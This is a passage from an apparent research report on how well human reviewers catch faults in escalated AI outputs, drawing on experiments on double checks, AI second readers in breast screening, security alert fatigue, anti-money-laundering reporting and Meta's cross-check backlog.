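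These experiments still don't match a shared inbox exactly. The Berlin participants knew that a partner was checking the same items at that moment, whereas a referee who takes a case from the inbox may be the only person who will read it. If the software shows her that the case is now hers, she may work as hard as someone who was always alone. The experiments apply more directly when an organisation asks several people to look at the same AI output and comment if they see a problem. They don't cover checks made one after another, where one person's finished work can influence the next.

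### Meta's test of naming a reviewer

Meta has tested a remedy on a large scale. Its engineers must have a colleague approve each code change, and they can send the request to a whole team instead of one person. Each member of that team might then think "someone else will probably review this" (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, 2025).

In spring 2023 the researchers randomly divided about 12,500 developers who submitted code changes into two groups. Review requests sent to a team stayed as they were for one group, while for the other the software also assigned each request to one person, picked at random from the three reviewers it ranked most suitable. This cut the time changes spent in review by 11.6%. The measure included waiting and active reviewing, but not the time developers spent reworking their code.

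The researchers had also chosen the time reviewers spent looking at each code change as a guardrail measure, meaning one they didn't want the new system to make worse. It did not drop significantly. One engineer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other work, but the researchers found no significant delay in changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then applied the new system to all requests that had gone only to a team.

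This is the strongest evidence in this area about real work, because the engineers were doing their ordinary jobs and the groups were random. But it measured delay, not errors caught. Reviewers who spent as long on each change as before may still have caught more or fewer faults. Counting the bugs that later appeared in the approved code would have measured this directly, but Rigby and colleagues don't report such a count.

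The test also can't separate the effect of being named from that of being suitable. The software picked someone who probably knew the code or had often reviewed that author's work, and that familiarity alone might have made the review faster once they noticed the request. A comparison with naming a randomly chosen team member would have shown how much being named contributed. This hardly matters to an organisation that only wants shorter queues, but one that can't tell which reviewers suit which cases may see a smaller gain.

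Meta's result also fits the volunteer's dilemma. The rest of the team could still review the change, but the software showed everyone whose turn it was. The game's identical players have no such way to coordinate. Because the test measured speed, it can't show whether named ownership also makes people answer for what they approve, which is a separate design question.

### Obvious emergencies and hidden faults

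Almost all the students who heard the seizure believed it was real, so they only had to decide whether to act. A referee who sees a case waiting in the inbox also knows that somebody needs to open it. The bystander experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to how long the case will wait. They are a much weaker guide to what happens once she opens it, because she has to read the file to learn that the letter is missing. The Berlin experiments are closer to this part of her job, since participants could find a failure only by clicking through to the raw data.

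Delay is also easier to correct in an inbox than in an emergency. A seizure is over in minutes, so a student who hesitated lost the chance to help. A case stays in the queue, and a manager who sees that it has waited four days can assign it to someone. She is less likely to notice that a referee opened another case within the hour, skimmed it and approved it.

Darley and Latané distinguish between reporting an emergency, which almost anyone can do, and intervening directly, which may take skill. Their students only had to report the seizure. They responded just as quickly when they believed the other listener was a premedical student who occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards, although only five people took part in that version. Pressing "refer" is also a kind of report, but the referee who takes the case from the inbox has to intervene directly, so expertise should matter more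 to her. Four referees may sensibly leave a dispute about unsafe staffing to the fifth, who knows that area of law, but the case will still go unread if she is on holiday or doesn't know they are waiting for her.

Making the queue more transparent could help with this, but it could also mislead people about hidden faults. Blair and colleagues mention another explanation for the bystander effect, pluralistic ignorance, in which people who see others doing nothing conclude that nothing is wrong. This couldn't happen over the intercom, where the students couldn't observe each other, or in the email experiment, where the request was plain, but it could happen in an inbox that shows who has opened each case. Suppose three referees open the care worker's appeal, see how long it is and close it again. The fourth sees their names, may take them as a sign that the draft is sound, and could approve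 it even though nobody has read the letter.

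## What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer who reads an escalated case properly is useful only if she finds faults that the first reviewer missed. The more her mistakes resemble his, the fewer she is likely to find.

### The arithmetic of independence

If a reviewer finds 70% of faults and an equally skilled colleague independently checks the same items, she should find 70% of the 30% he missed, which brings the pair to 91%. A third such reviewer would bring the total to 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses these figures to explain the appeal of double checks in hospitals and airports, but warns that people who know about each other are rarely independent.

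If the first reviewer finds a share d of the faults, and the second finds a share s of those the first missed, together they find d + (1 − d)s. The calculation above assumes that s equals d. If the first reviewer finds 70% of the faults and the second finds only 20% of the rest, together they find 76%.

If 50 of 1,000 Nevada drafts were faulty, the first referee would find 35 of them and miss 15. A colleague who then read all 1,000 would find ten or eleven of those 15 if she were independent of the first referee, but only three if she found 20% of them. She would have to read about 95 drafts for each extra faulty one she found in the first case, and 333 in the second.

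The share s can be low even when both reviewers work hard and never communicate, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. In *The Effect of Job Performance Aids on Quality Assurance*, a study by Fosshage at Sandia National Laboratories, 24 novices watched someone build two Lego models with deliberate mistakes and pointed out the ones they noticed. Nearly all noticed when the right pieces were put together in the wrong arrangement. But on five of the 14 faults, all involving bricks with the wrong markings, only 8% to 25% noticed.

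On average, the observers caught about 63% of the faults. Two independent observers with that average might be expected to catch 86%. But calculating the rate separately for each of the 14 faults gives an average of only 75%, because a second observer would probably miss the wrong markings too. A letter that a fluent draft leaves out may be more like a wrong marking than a misplaced brick, so a second reviewer may also miss it.

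Other misses happen mostly by chance, and a second look helps more with those. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people searched for a letter T among many Ls and saw each display twice. In one version, they missed 41% of the targets the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. If the misses had been completely independent, they would have missed 15% both times. On the second look, they therefore found about half of the targets they had missed on the first. Wolfe and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of misses across the experiments were random.

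In the experiment, the same person looked both times, so two different people might do better still. However, all the participants could recognise a T, whereas a referee who doesn't know that unsafe staffing can be a good reason to quit may read the letter twice and attach no importance to it either time.

### Whether the first reviewer slackens

Several experiments have found no evidence that the first person makes less effort because someone else will check after them, which is a common worry about double checks.

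Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied people who look for hidden defects in materials without cutting them open. Her 29 participants, mostly trainees, examined 20 ultrasound images of a copper part for a nuclear waste canister twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would examine the same images afterwards. Either way, they missed an average of about one of the 37 signs of defects. They measured five incorrectly when working alone and six when expecting a partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

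This is only moderate evidence. The participants found almost everything, so extra effort could hardly have raised their detection rate in either condition, although the measurements left more room for a difference. They also did both versions in a short time and, as Bertović notes, may have approached them in the same way.

Two later sets of experiments in Berlin suggest the same thing. In 2022, Cymek and Dietrich Manzey had people check the quality of chemicals in a simulated plant while doing two other tasks. Cymek reports that those who checked first did not reduce their effort, whether or not the second person would see their findings. Her 2024 experiments, which used simulated mammograms and no competing tasks, gave the same result. First inspectors who knew that a partner would see their marks spent longer on each image than people working alone (8.89 seconds against 7.62), though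 this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

These findings count against the simplest explanation of why double checks fail, that each person leaves the work to the other. Knowing that somebody will check later does not seem to be enough to make the first person careless. In the earlier Berlin experiments, however, people who monitored a machine at the same time as a partner did slacken, so it may matter whether the two people work simultaneously or one after the other.

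But the first inspectors all had to judge each image themselves, either by marking a target or by moving on without marking one. They couldn't send a difficult image to their partner undecided. The experiments therefore suggest that people still take care over a verdict when someone else will check it. They don't show how carefully people look when they can avoid giving a verdict.

### When the second reviewer can see the first one's findings

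The second reviewer sometimes makes less effort, an effect Cymek examined closely in experiments in 2024. Participants searched for the letter E in grainy images made to resemble mammograms, while ignoring the letter F. The images were blurred except for a small square around the mouse pointer, so the software could record how much of each image a person had examined. Only 10% of the 320 images contained a target. A coloured frame put people under mild time pressure.

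Some participants worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second member of a pair and that only the pair's combined result would count. Nobody was actually connected to anyone else. Cymek matched people into pairs afterwards and counted a target as found if either of them had marked it.

The first experiment, with 60 people, used blinded second review, in which the second inspector does not see the first one's findings. In the second, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were all correct for the first three quarters of the session, then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had tired and missed all nine remaining targets.

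| | Findings hidden: targets found, out of 9 | Findings visible: targets found, out of the last 9 | Findings visible: seconds per image | Findings visible: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 3.58 | 3.21 | 7.62 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 4.47 | 4.00 | 8.89 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 4.10 | 3.05 | 7.02 | 0.42 |
| Pair combined | 6.38 | 6.06 | 16.04 | 4.28 |

When findings were hidden, neither member of the pair spent less time or searched less of the image than people working alone. When findings were visible, second inspectors spent almost two seconds less per image than first inspectors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But they were not reliably quicker than people working alone, so part of the difference may come from first inspectors making extra effort.

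Pairs found nearly twice as many targets as individuals in both experiments. When the second inspector couldn't see the first's marks, pairs found 71% of targets, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working independently at the solo detection rate. They also raised more false alarms than individuals. Seeing the first inspector's marks made second inspectors much more reluctant to add their own, and they raised the fewest false alarms.

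The 2022 experiments found a larger drop. Second inspectors who could see the findings of a highly reliable partner did far less checking than people working alone and missed more defects. They didn't spend the time they saved on the task that was solely their responsibility. The drop did not occur under blinded review. Even with the drop, pairs found more defects than individuals. Cymek suggests that the effect may have been stronger in 2022 because participants had several tasks at once. A referee with forty cases waiting is probably in a similar position.

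The first checker's reliability matters too. In a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, which both Cymek and Bertović describe, people checking a document missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the first checker was less reliable.

In a second experiment, Bertović gave 55 people an unreliable partner's inspection report, which contained 13 errors, including missed defects, false alarms and wrong measurements. Some of them read that the inspector had years of experience, but this made no difference to their work. They could see his mistakes, and most rated their own performance above his. They found defects he had missed and removed false alarms, but they made as many measurement errors as he had. Nobody checked the images without a report, so the experiment can't show how much the report affected them.

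If AI drafts affect people in the same way, a second reviewer would add less as the drafts improved, and the few remaining faults would be more likely to get through.

Another reason to be cautious about the pairs' good results is that Cymek gave each pair credit for anything either person found, so a second inspector could never cancel out a partner's correct finding. In most organisations, however, somebody has to make a single decision. If the first referee notices the missing letter but escalates the case without mentioning it, the pair catches the fault only if the second referee notices it too. With the figures from the start of this section, that lowers their chance of catching it from 91% to 70%.

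### Checking after a robot

In most AI review, a machine works on the item before any person sees it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested how this affects the person who checks next. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The other half had watched a robotic arm move from board to board, and believed it had inspected the boards first and marked the defects it found.

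The robot's marks were also scripted. They were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, then missed five defects. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while students working alone found 4.2.

The two groups examined similar shares of each board and took similar amounts of time, about 19 seconds per board at first and 11 by the end. Both groups said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. The students who followed the robot kept moving the pointer over the boards, but Cymek and colleagues suggest that they paid less attention to what it uncovered.

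The experiment was small, and its main result depends on five defects. But if the explanation is right, even a record of how long a referee spent on each page wouldn't show how much she took in.

Judging by the total number of defects found, the robot was still worth using. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students who followed it found about three more, for a total of roughly 98%, compared with about 80% for students working alone. But the person's job was to find what the robot missed, and the students who followed it found 66% of those defects, compared with 85% for those working alone.

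### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. A systematic review published in 2020 found insufficient evidence that this reduces errors, although the arithmetic suggests it clearly should. As *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* points out, most of the studies in that review did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it, so the review can't show whether a proper double check works.

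*Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, a research summary by the consultancy Human Reliability, reports on a later study of nurses treating children in hospital. The nurses complied with mandatory double checks more than 90% of the time, but made truly independent checks for only about 1% of doses. In the other cases, one nurse might, for example, have told the other what to expect by asking for confirmation that a syringe held five milligrams of morphine. The study found no significant link between mandatory double checks and fewer errors.

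The summary describes a practice its author had previously observed on hospital wards, which some nurses called a "goldfish check". One nurse held up a bag of clear liquid from a distance, and another confirmed that it was saline, though she could only tell that it contained no goldfish. The author also saw careful checks, particularly when a nurse was new or a drug was powerful.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise on opioid safety, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did. A check this partial can easily appear complete in the records. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, makes the same point and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the causes of partial checking.

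Nurses sometimes chose to double-check a medicine when the rules did not require it. According to Human Reliability, the study on children's wards linked these voluntary checks to a small but significant reduction in errors. These checks are the closest hospital parallel to escalation, because somebody asks for help with a particular item. They may not have caused the reduction, since the nurses who asked may have been more careful or had more time. But the finding fits the idea that a second person helps most when there is a reason for involving them.

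Evidence from outside hospitals is limited. Human Reliability describes a 2023 review that found only nine relevant studies, mostly small ones with student participants, and no sign that two people detected more errors than one. Cymek's later experiments, from 2024, did find a clear advantage for pairs.

### When second reviewers overrule correct findings

Breast screening has a formal procedure, called arbitration, for disagreements between reviewers. In Britain, two people read each mammogram and say whether the woman should return for further tests. If they disagree, other readers decide. Some centres also send cases to arbitration when both readers want to recall the woman.

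Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when AI replaces the second reader. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that needed it. The women's later records showed who had developed cancer, including cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next screening about three years later.

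Before arbitration, pairing a human reader with AI seemed to offer a large advantage. At least one of the pair flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. For cancers found at the next screening, the figures were 34% and 13%. After arbitration, most of this advantage was gone. The pair with AI caught about 9% of the first group of cancers and 8% of the second, compared with about 6% of each for two human readers.

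The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recalled a woman with cancer. Radiologists had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening. Another 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 were found at the next one.

Not all of the 93 warnings that the arbitrators dismissed were good. The researchers could check where the AI had marked a problem in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of those it had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who looked there and saw healthy tissue had judged the mark correctly, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. Arbitration also cleared roughly 3,900 healthy women whom the AI or the human reader paired with it would otherwise have recalled. The arrangement with AI was no worse than two human readers at finding cancers or clearing healthy women.

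In at least 44 of the 84 cases, however, the AI had marked the cancer and the arbitrators still sent the woman home. Warren and colleagues think better explanations from the AI might help. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arrangement. A mark shows where a problem might be but not why it is worrying, and a referral marked "complex case" gives the second reviewer even less information.

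Human warnings can be lost in the same way. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* examined Swiss women whose cancers had appeared between screenings. In 26.1% of these cases, radiologists had noticed something at the previous screening and discussed it at a consensus meeting. Such meetings normally considered about 10% of all screening cases, so the radiologists' doubts had some value. But only about half of the women they discussed had further tests, and those tests found no cancer. Because the study covered only cancers that screening had missed, it can't show how many others the meetings caught.

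Second readers may also reject correct findings in an ordinary double check. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after an AI system or another radiologist had marked suspicious areas. The second readers could accept the marks, remove them or add others. Each radiologist's review of each breast counted as one reading, and 368 of the 1,760 readings involved cancer.

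| First reader's result | Readings | Second reader got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Found the cancer | 316 | 303 |
| Missed the cancer | 52 | 20 |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 |
| Correctly cleared the breast | 998 | 943 |

The second readers found 20 of the 52 missed cancers (38%) but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found. The share of cancers found therefore rose only from 86% to 88%. If they had kept those 13, it would have risen to 91%. The second readers did more to reduce false alarms, which fell from 394 to 256.

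The AI appears to have marked all 13 of the dismissed cancers. Sossavi and colleagues also found that second readers were about twice as likely to correct a wrong reading from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague, mainly by removing false alarms. Their scepticism of the AI therefore helped them correct its mistakes but sometimes led them to reject its correct findings. The study can't show how much the marks influenced the second readers, since nobody measured how many cancers they would have found without the marks.

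*Does More Advice Help?* reports a similar trade-off in two experiments, in which 944 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with advice from an AI. When participants always saw a second opinion as well, they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, so their accuracy did not improve significantly. It made little difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI. A second opinion helps only if it casts doubt mainly on wrong answers, and the researchers think these helped little partly because they often disagreed with the AI when it was right.

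### What changes when an item arrives marked as doubtful

Unlike an item in a routine double check, an escalated item comes with a hint that something may be wrong. That hint could matter because people tend to miss things they rarely find. Cymek notes that airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images partly to counter this. Escalation can have a similar effect without fakes if first reviewers choose well, because the items they send on contain more faults. In the *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Robinson and Johnston describe 815 women whose two readers had disagreed at one screening unit. Arbitrators recalled 312 of them and found 40 cancers, or about 49 per 1,000 women discussed. Screening at the London centres had found about eight per 1,000 women screened. The populations differ, but an arbitrator has more reason to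 expect a cancer than someone reading ordinary mammograms.

Reviewers don't necessarily spend longer on cases that are more likely to contain a problem. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI system flagged 1,345 cases for an additional human review. Readers recalled 55 women after this review, and 11 of them had cancer. For about 90% of the flagged cases, readers took no longer than they would for a routine mammogram, which takes about a minute. The researchers interpret this as experienced readers quickly rejecting poor warnings, often after comparing earlier images. They may well be right, but reading times alone can't show whether a reader dismissed a warning confidently or carelessly.

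An escalation from a respected colleague can also reassure the second reviewer, who may assume that he has already examined everything except the point he was unsure about. The 1997 document study suggests that she would then check less carefully. The same referral might therefore be read less thoroughly when it comes from the most careful referee in the office than when it comes from a trainee.

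Second reviewers may correct more mistakes if they know who reviewed the case first. In a random half of the cases, Sossavi and colleagues told second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist. The second readers corrected the first reader's mistakes in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they didn't. A label such as "AI draft, not yet compared with the file" might help a referee in the same way, though nobody has tested this with escalated rulings.

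Whether the second referee should see the first reviewer's note is harder to decide. If the first reviewer has written a note asking whether unsafe staffing counts as a good reason to quit, the second referee will learn about the letter, which she might otherwise miss. She may also focus on that question and overlook a mistake in the man's employment dates. Cymek expected visible marks to narrow people's search in this way, but her second inspectors examined about as much of each image as people working alone. However, they had only one kind of target to find, while a case file can contain many kinds of fault.

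Bertović recommends that an inspector called in after a critical defect has been found should not know about the finding, so that it doesn't influence the second inspection. This works best when someone later compares the two results, as screening programmes do. If a referee escalates a case and nobody shows her note to the second referee, the letter she found could be overlooked.

The second referee could instead read the file and record her own view before opening the note. She could then find other faults, and would still learn about the letter. The note might persuade her to abandon a correct view, as the AI's recommendations did in the heartbeat experiment, but her original view would remain on record. However, she would have to read the whole file, which takes much longer than answering one question.

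## What happens when escalations exceed the capacity to review them

A second reviewer's time is limited, so every item she receives leaves less time for the others. Past a certain point, she finds fewer faults even though colleagues send her more faulty items.

### Three hundred minutes

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 items, 20 of them faulty, and a second reviewer has 300 minutes to review everything the first reviewers escalate. Selective first reviewers might send her 50 items, including 15 of the faulty ones. More cautious reviewers might send her 300, including 18 of the faulty ones.

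| | Selective | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Items escalated | 50 | 300 |
| Faulty items among them | 15 | 18 |
| Minutes for each item | 6 | 1 |
| Share of those faults she finds (assumed) | 90% | 50% |
| Faults she finds | 13.5 | 9 |
| Faulty items that go out | 6.5 | 11 |

The detection rates are assumptions for illustration, but the cautious approach would do better only if she found more than 75% of the faults at one minute per item. If detection followed the formula in Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who finds 90% of faults in six minutes would find only about 32% in one minute, and the cautious approach would catch fewer than six faults.

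She could instead spend six minutes each on 50 of the 300 items and leave the other 250 unreviewed. If she picked the 50 at random, they would include about three faulty items, and she would catch 2.7 on average.

The cautious first reviewers have better records than the selective ones because they approved two faulty items instead of five. If their managers blame them only for the faulty items they approve, they have no reason to escalate less.

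Lijo's formula also gives a rough threshold for when one more escalation is worthwhile. If the selective reviewers sent 60 items instead of 50, their colleague would have five minutes for each and find 85% of the faults. The ten extra items would have to include 0.8 faulty ones to keep the total number of faults found from falling, so each would need about an 8% chance of being faulty. The items they had been approving are faulty only 0.5% of the time. In the earlier Nevada example, escalating to a careful colleague was worthwhile above 4.3%, but that assumed she had time to spare. When she has none, the threshold must also account for the faults she will miss in other people's items.

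AI makes a shortage of reviewers more likely, because an organisation can increase the number of drafts much faster than the number of people who can read them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures when AI agents work together.

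### When banks report too much

Economists have studied a similar problem in reports of money laundering. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how penalties for missing a suspicious transaction can make these reports less useful.

In the model, a single transaction has a small chance of being money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor it and receive a high or low signal, which is usually right. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based on whether the bank filed a report. If it proves that an unreported transaction was money laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent transaction.

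The government's attention in this model is limited by the cost of investigation, which rises with the square of the effort, rather than by a fixed queue or working day. It therefore works harder on transactions that seem more likely to be criminal. The government can use reports to decide where to look if the bank reports only high signals, but it learns nothing from them if the bank reports everything.

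A bank that sees a low signal still can't be sure that the transaction is innocent, so it will report the transaction if the fine, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the cost of filing. If the fine is large enough, reporting every transaction becomes the cheapest choice.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that 5% of transactions are money laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a high signal then has a 32% chance of being money laundering, and one with a low signal has a 0.6% chance. Let the government's chance of uncovering the truth be twice the probability that it assigns to a crime, and let monitoring and filing each cost the bank 1. Takáts's formulas then give these results:

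| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Share of money laundering that the government proves |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 250 | Neither monitors nor reports | 10% |
| About 2,200 to 14,800 | Monitors and reports only high signals | 58% |
| Above about 14,800 | Monitors and reports everything | 10% |

Between 250 and 2,200, the model has no stable outcome in which both sides stick to a single choice. Raising a low fine eventually makes the reports useful, but raising it too far makes them useless again. This is worse than having no fine, because the bank pays to monitor and report everything while the government learns nothing.

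Takáts concludes that the fine for failing to report money laundering should go down when the laundering does more harm. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught. Unless the fine falls, the bank will start reporting everything. A manager who responds to a serious AI error by both auditing more approvals and punishing misses more severely could likewise lead first reviewers to escalate everything.

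He proposes smaller fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. The fee would make a bank consider how each report it files dilutes all the others. The proceeds could go back to the banking industry as a whole, because the fee is meant to change behaviour rather than raise money.

The model matches escalation closely in that a first reviewer may also be blamed for approving a faulty item but not for escalating a sound one. The match is weaker because banks in the model can only report or stay silent, whereas a reviewer can explain what troubles her. Specific notes would let her colleague pick out the urgent cases even in a crowded queue. Referrals marked only "complex case" are much closer to the reports in the model.

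### Evidence for and against the model

Takáts compared the model with American data. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering fell after 1999, their peak year, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly constant. The agency that collects the reports complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

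These trends are consistent with the model but don't prove it. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities, especially after the attacks of September 2001. The figures also cover only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, so they leave out reports that helped to convict someone of a more serious crime.

Evidence from Italy suggests that more pressure doesn't always make reports less useful. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that not all of the additional reports were poor. This is consistent with the model, in which stronger incentives improve reporting until they become excessive. Inspectors can also look at how a bank chooses what to report, whereas the fines in the model punish banks only for what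 they fail to report.

Unger and van Waarden (2009) write in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* that the number of reports fell in the Netherlands while their quality improved. They attribute the contrast with the United States partly to a more cooperative relationship between Dutch authorities and banks. The countries differ in many other ways, which weakens the comparison as evidence for any single cause, but it suggests that people who can discuss borderline cases with whoever receives the reports may feel less need to report them all.

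### How security teams handle alerts

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, receive more alerts each day than they can handle. Software raises an alert when network activity matches a rule. A first-tier analyst looks at the surrounding activity and either closes the alert or escalates it. Written criteria usually guide this choice, and might require escalation if the alert involves an administrator's account or an important server, or if the analyst can't explain the activity within a set time. A second-tier analyst investigates escalated alerts, contains any attack, and records the cause when closing the case.

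For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 analysts. The participants confirmed that their tools produced very high rates of false alarms. The 99% in the title reflects how practitioners see the problem and isn't a measured industry average.

The analysts attributed most alarms to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the software correctly detects an activity that turns out to be legitimate. For example, an administrator testing the network may look just like an intruder. More sensitive software wouldn't solve this, because the analyst needs to know what the administrator was supposed to be doing. Similarly, a system could correctly flag a benefit ruling as unusual, but a referee would still have to read the file to learn whether the ruling is wrong.

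In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023), Layman and Roden had participants decide whether simulated alarms were real. Half of one group's alarms were false, compared with 86% of the other's. The second group took 40% longer, and the alarms it judged to be real were 47% less likely to be real attacks. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

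Most of the 47% drop could occur without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose an analyst correctly escalates 80% of real alarms and wrongly escalates 20% of false ones. If half of all alarms are false, 80% of her escalations will be real. If 86% are false, only 39% will be, even though her judgment hasn't changed. Second-tier analysts who see more false alarms among her escalations might start to take them less seriously.

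That is one cause of alert fatigue, in which people stop examining warnings closely because so many have been false. The experiment doesn't show how severe the fatigue would become over months of real work. It does suggest that a second reviewer should know what a colleague had to choose from before judging her by the share of her escalations that turn out to be faulty.

Language models could take over some of the first tier's work. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in one security operations centre asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mainly used it to understand technical details, such as what a command does, and to improve their writing, but made the decisions themselves. Meta plans to delegate more, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, by using newer AI models for more of its content review and reserving people for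 the most sensitive and difficult cases.

When AI closes the easy alerts, the average remaining alert takes longer to review. Suppose a team receives 90 easy alerts a day that take two minutes each and ten hard ones that take 20. The work takes 380 minutes, or 3.8 minutes per alert. If AI correctly closes all the easy alerts, the team still needs 200 minutes a day for the hard ones. A manager who still allowed 3.8 minutes per alert would give the team only 38 minutes, and it would be overloaded despite receiving a tenth as many alerts.

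### Meta's cross-check programme

The best-documented case of escalations exceeding capacity comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Its systems sometimes remove posts that don't break its rules. To prevent the most damaging of these mistakes, Meta created cross-check, which sends some flagged posts to further reviewers before Meta acts on them. After a former employee leaked documents about the programme in 2021, Meta asked for advice from the Oversight Board, a body that reviews its content decisions. The Board published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* in December 2022.

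Posts could enter cross-check in two ways. Meta kept lists of accounts whose posts always received further review, including those of politicians, news organisations, celebrities and major advertisers. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* gives a total of about 660,000 listed users and other entities in October 2021. From that year, software also ranked flagged posts from other users by factors such as how likely the flag was to be a mistake and how many people would see the post. Meta sent high-ranking posts for review if it had enough reviewers.

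A listed account's post could go through five reviews. Software or a person first flagged it as breaking the rules. A regional team then looked at it, followed by a specialist team, which was the first with the authority to remove it. The specialists could consult lawyers and other departments, and finally senior executives. The post stayed online throughout, and the process ended as soon as any reviewer decided it broke no rules.

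More reviews therefore gave a harmful post more chances to stay up. If each reviewer wrongly cleared 10% of harmful posts, independently of the others, 19% would stay up after two further reviews and 34% after four. These percentages are only illustrative, and the specialists may have made fewer mistakes than the regional reviewers because they had more context. Meta gave the Oversight Board no data showing whether decisions made through cross-check were more accurate than Meta's ordinary ones.

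Meta aimed for the regional team to review posts within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. The company took more than five days on average to reach a final decision on listed accounts' posts. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta told the Oversight Board that most views happen while a post is new, so even a correct removal after five days could come too late to prevent most of the harm.

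In one case, a famous footballer posted a video with intimate images of another person without consent. It stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views. Meta blamed a backlog, but also said that it reviewed the most serious violations first and that the backlog consisted of posts it had assessed as probably less serious. The Oversight Board pointed out that it is hard to see how this video failed to reach the front of the queue if that system was working.

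The two groups of posts also competed for the same reviewers. Meta had guaranteed a review to listed accounts, so the regional teams had to review those accounts' posts before any that the software had ranked. The ranked posts stayed online for two to four days awaiting review. If nobody had reviewed them by then, Meta carried out its original decision, which usually meant removing them.

| Flagged post | While it waits for further review | If nobody reviews it |
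|---|---|---|
| From a listed account | Stays online | Stays online |
| From another account, ranked highly by the software | Stays online | Meta acts on the original flag after two to four days |
| From another account, not ranked highly | Does not wait | Meta acts on the original flag at once |

Reviewers cleared about 80% of the ranked posts they reached at the time of Meta's briefings in early 2022, and about 70% that spring. The Oversight Board therefore thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly removing many of the posts that nobody reviewed. The exact share of mistakes among those posts is uncertain, because reviewers presumably started with the posts most likely to be mistakes. For listed accounts, the share that reviewers cleared varied from 30% to 90%. The shortage of reviewers left harmful posts from prominent people online, while other users had harmless posts removed.

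### What Meta has changed

Meta told the board that it already removed some extremely severe content pending further review and made some other potentially harmful posts less visible. It promised to eliminate the backlog for listed accounts. It also agreed not to shorten the queue by having its software select fewer posts, and said it would consider reverting to the earlier decision on listed accounts' posts when volumes surged. But it declined to publish how many views harmful posts received while they waited, which would have been the most direct measure of the damage from delay.

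By the middle of 2023, Meta reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, the time to resolve 90% of these cases fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. This figure leaves out the other 10%, which could include the longest waits, and does not measure whether reviewers reached better decisions.

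A notification process also often delayed action against listed accounts. By late 2024, Meta had ended it for media organisations, businesses and creators. The company planned to end it for most politicians and public bodies too, keeping it only for the most sensitive accounts, such as those of national leaders.

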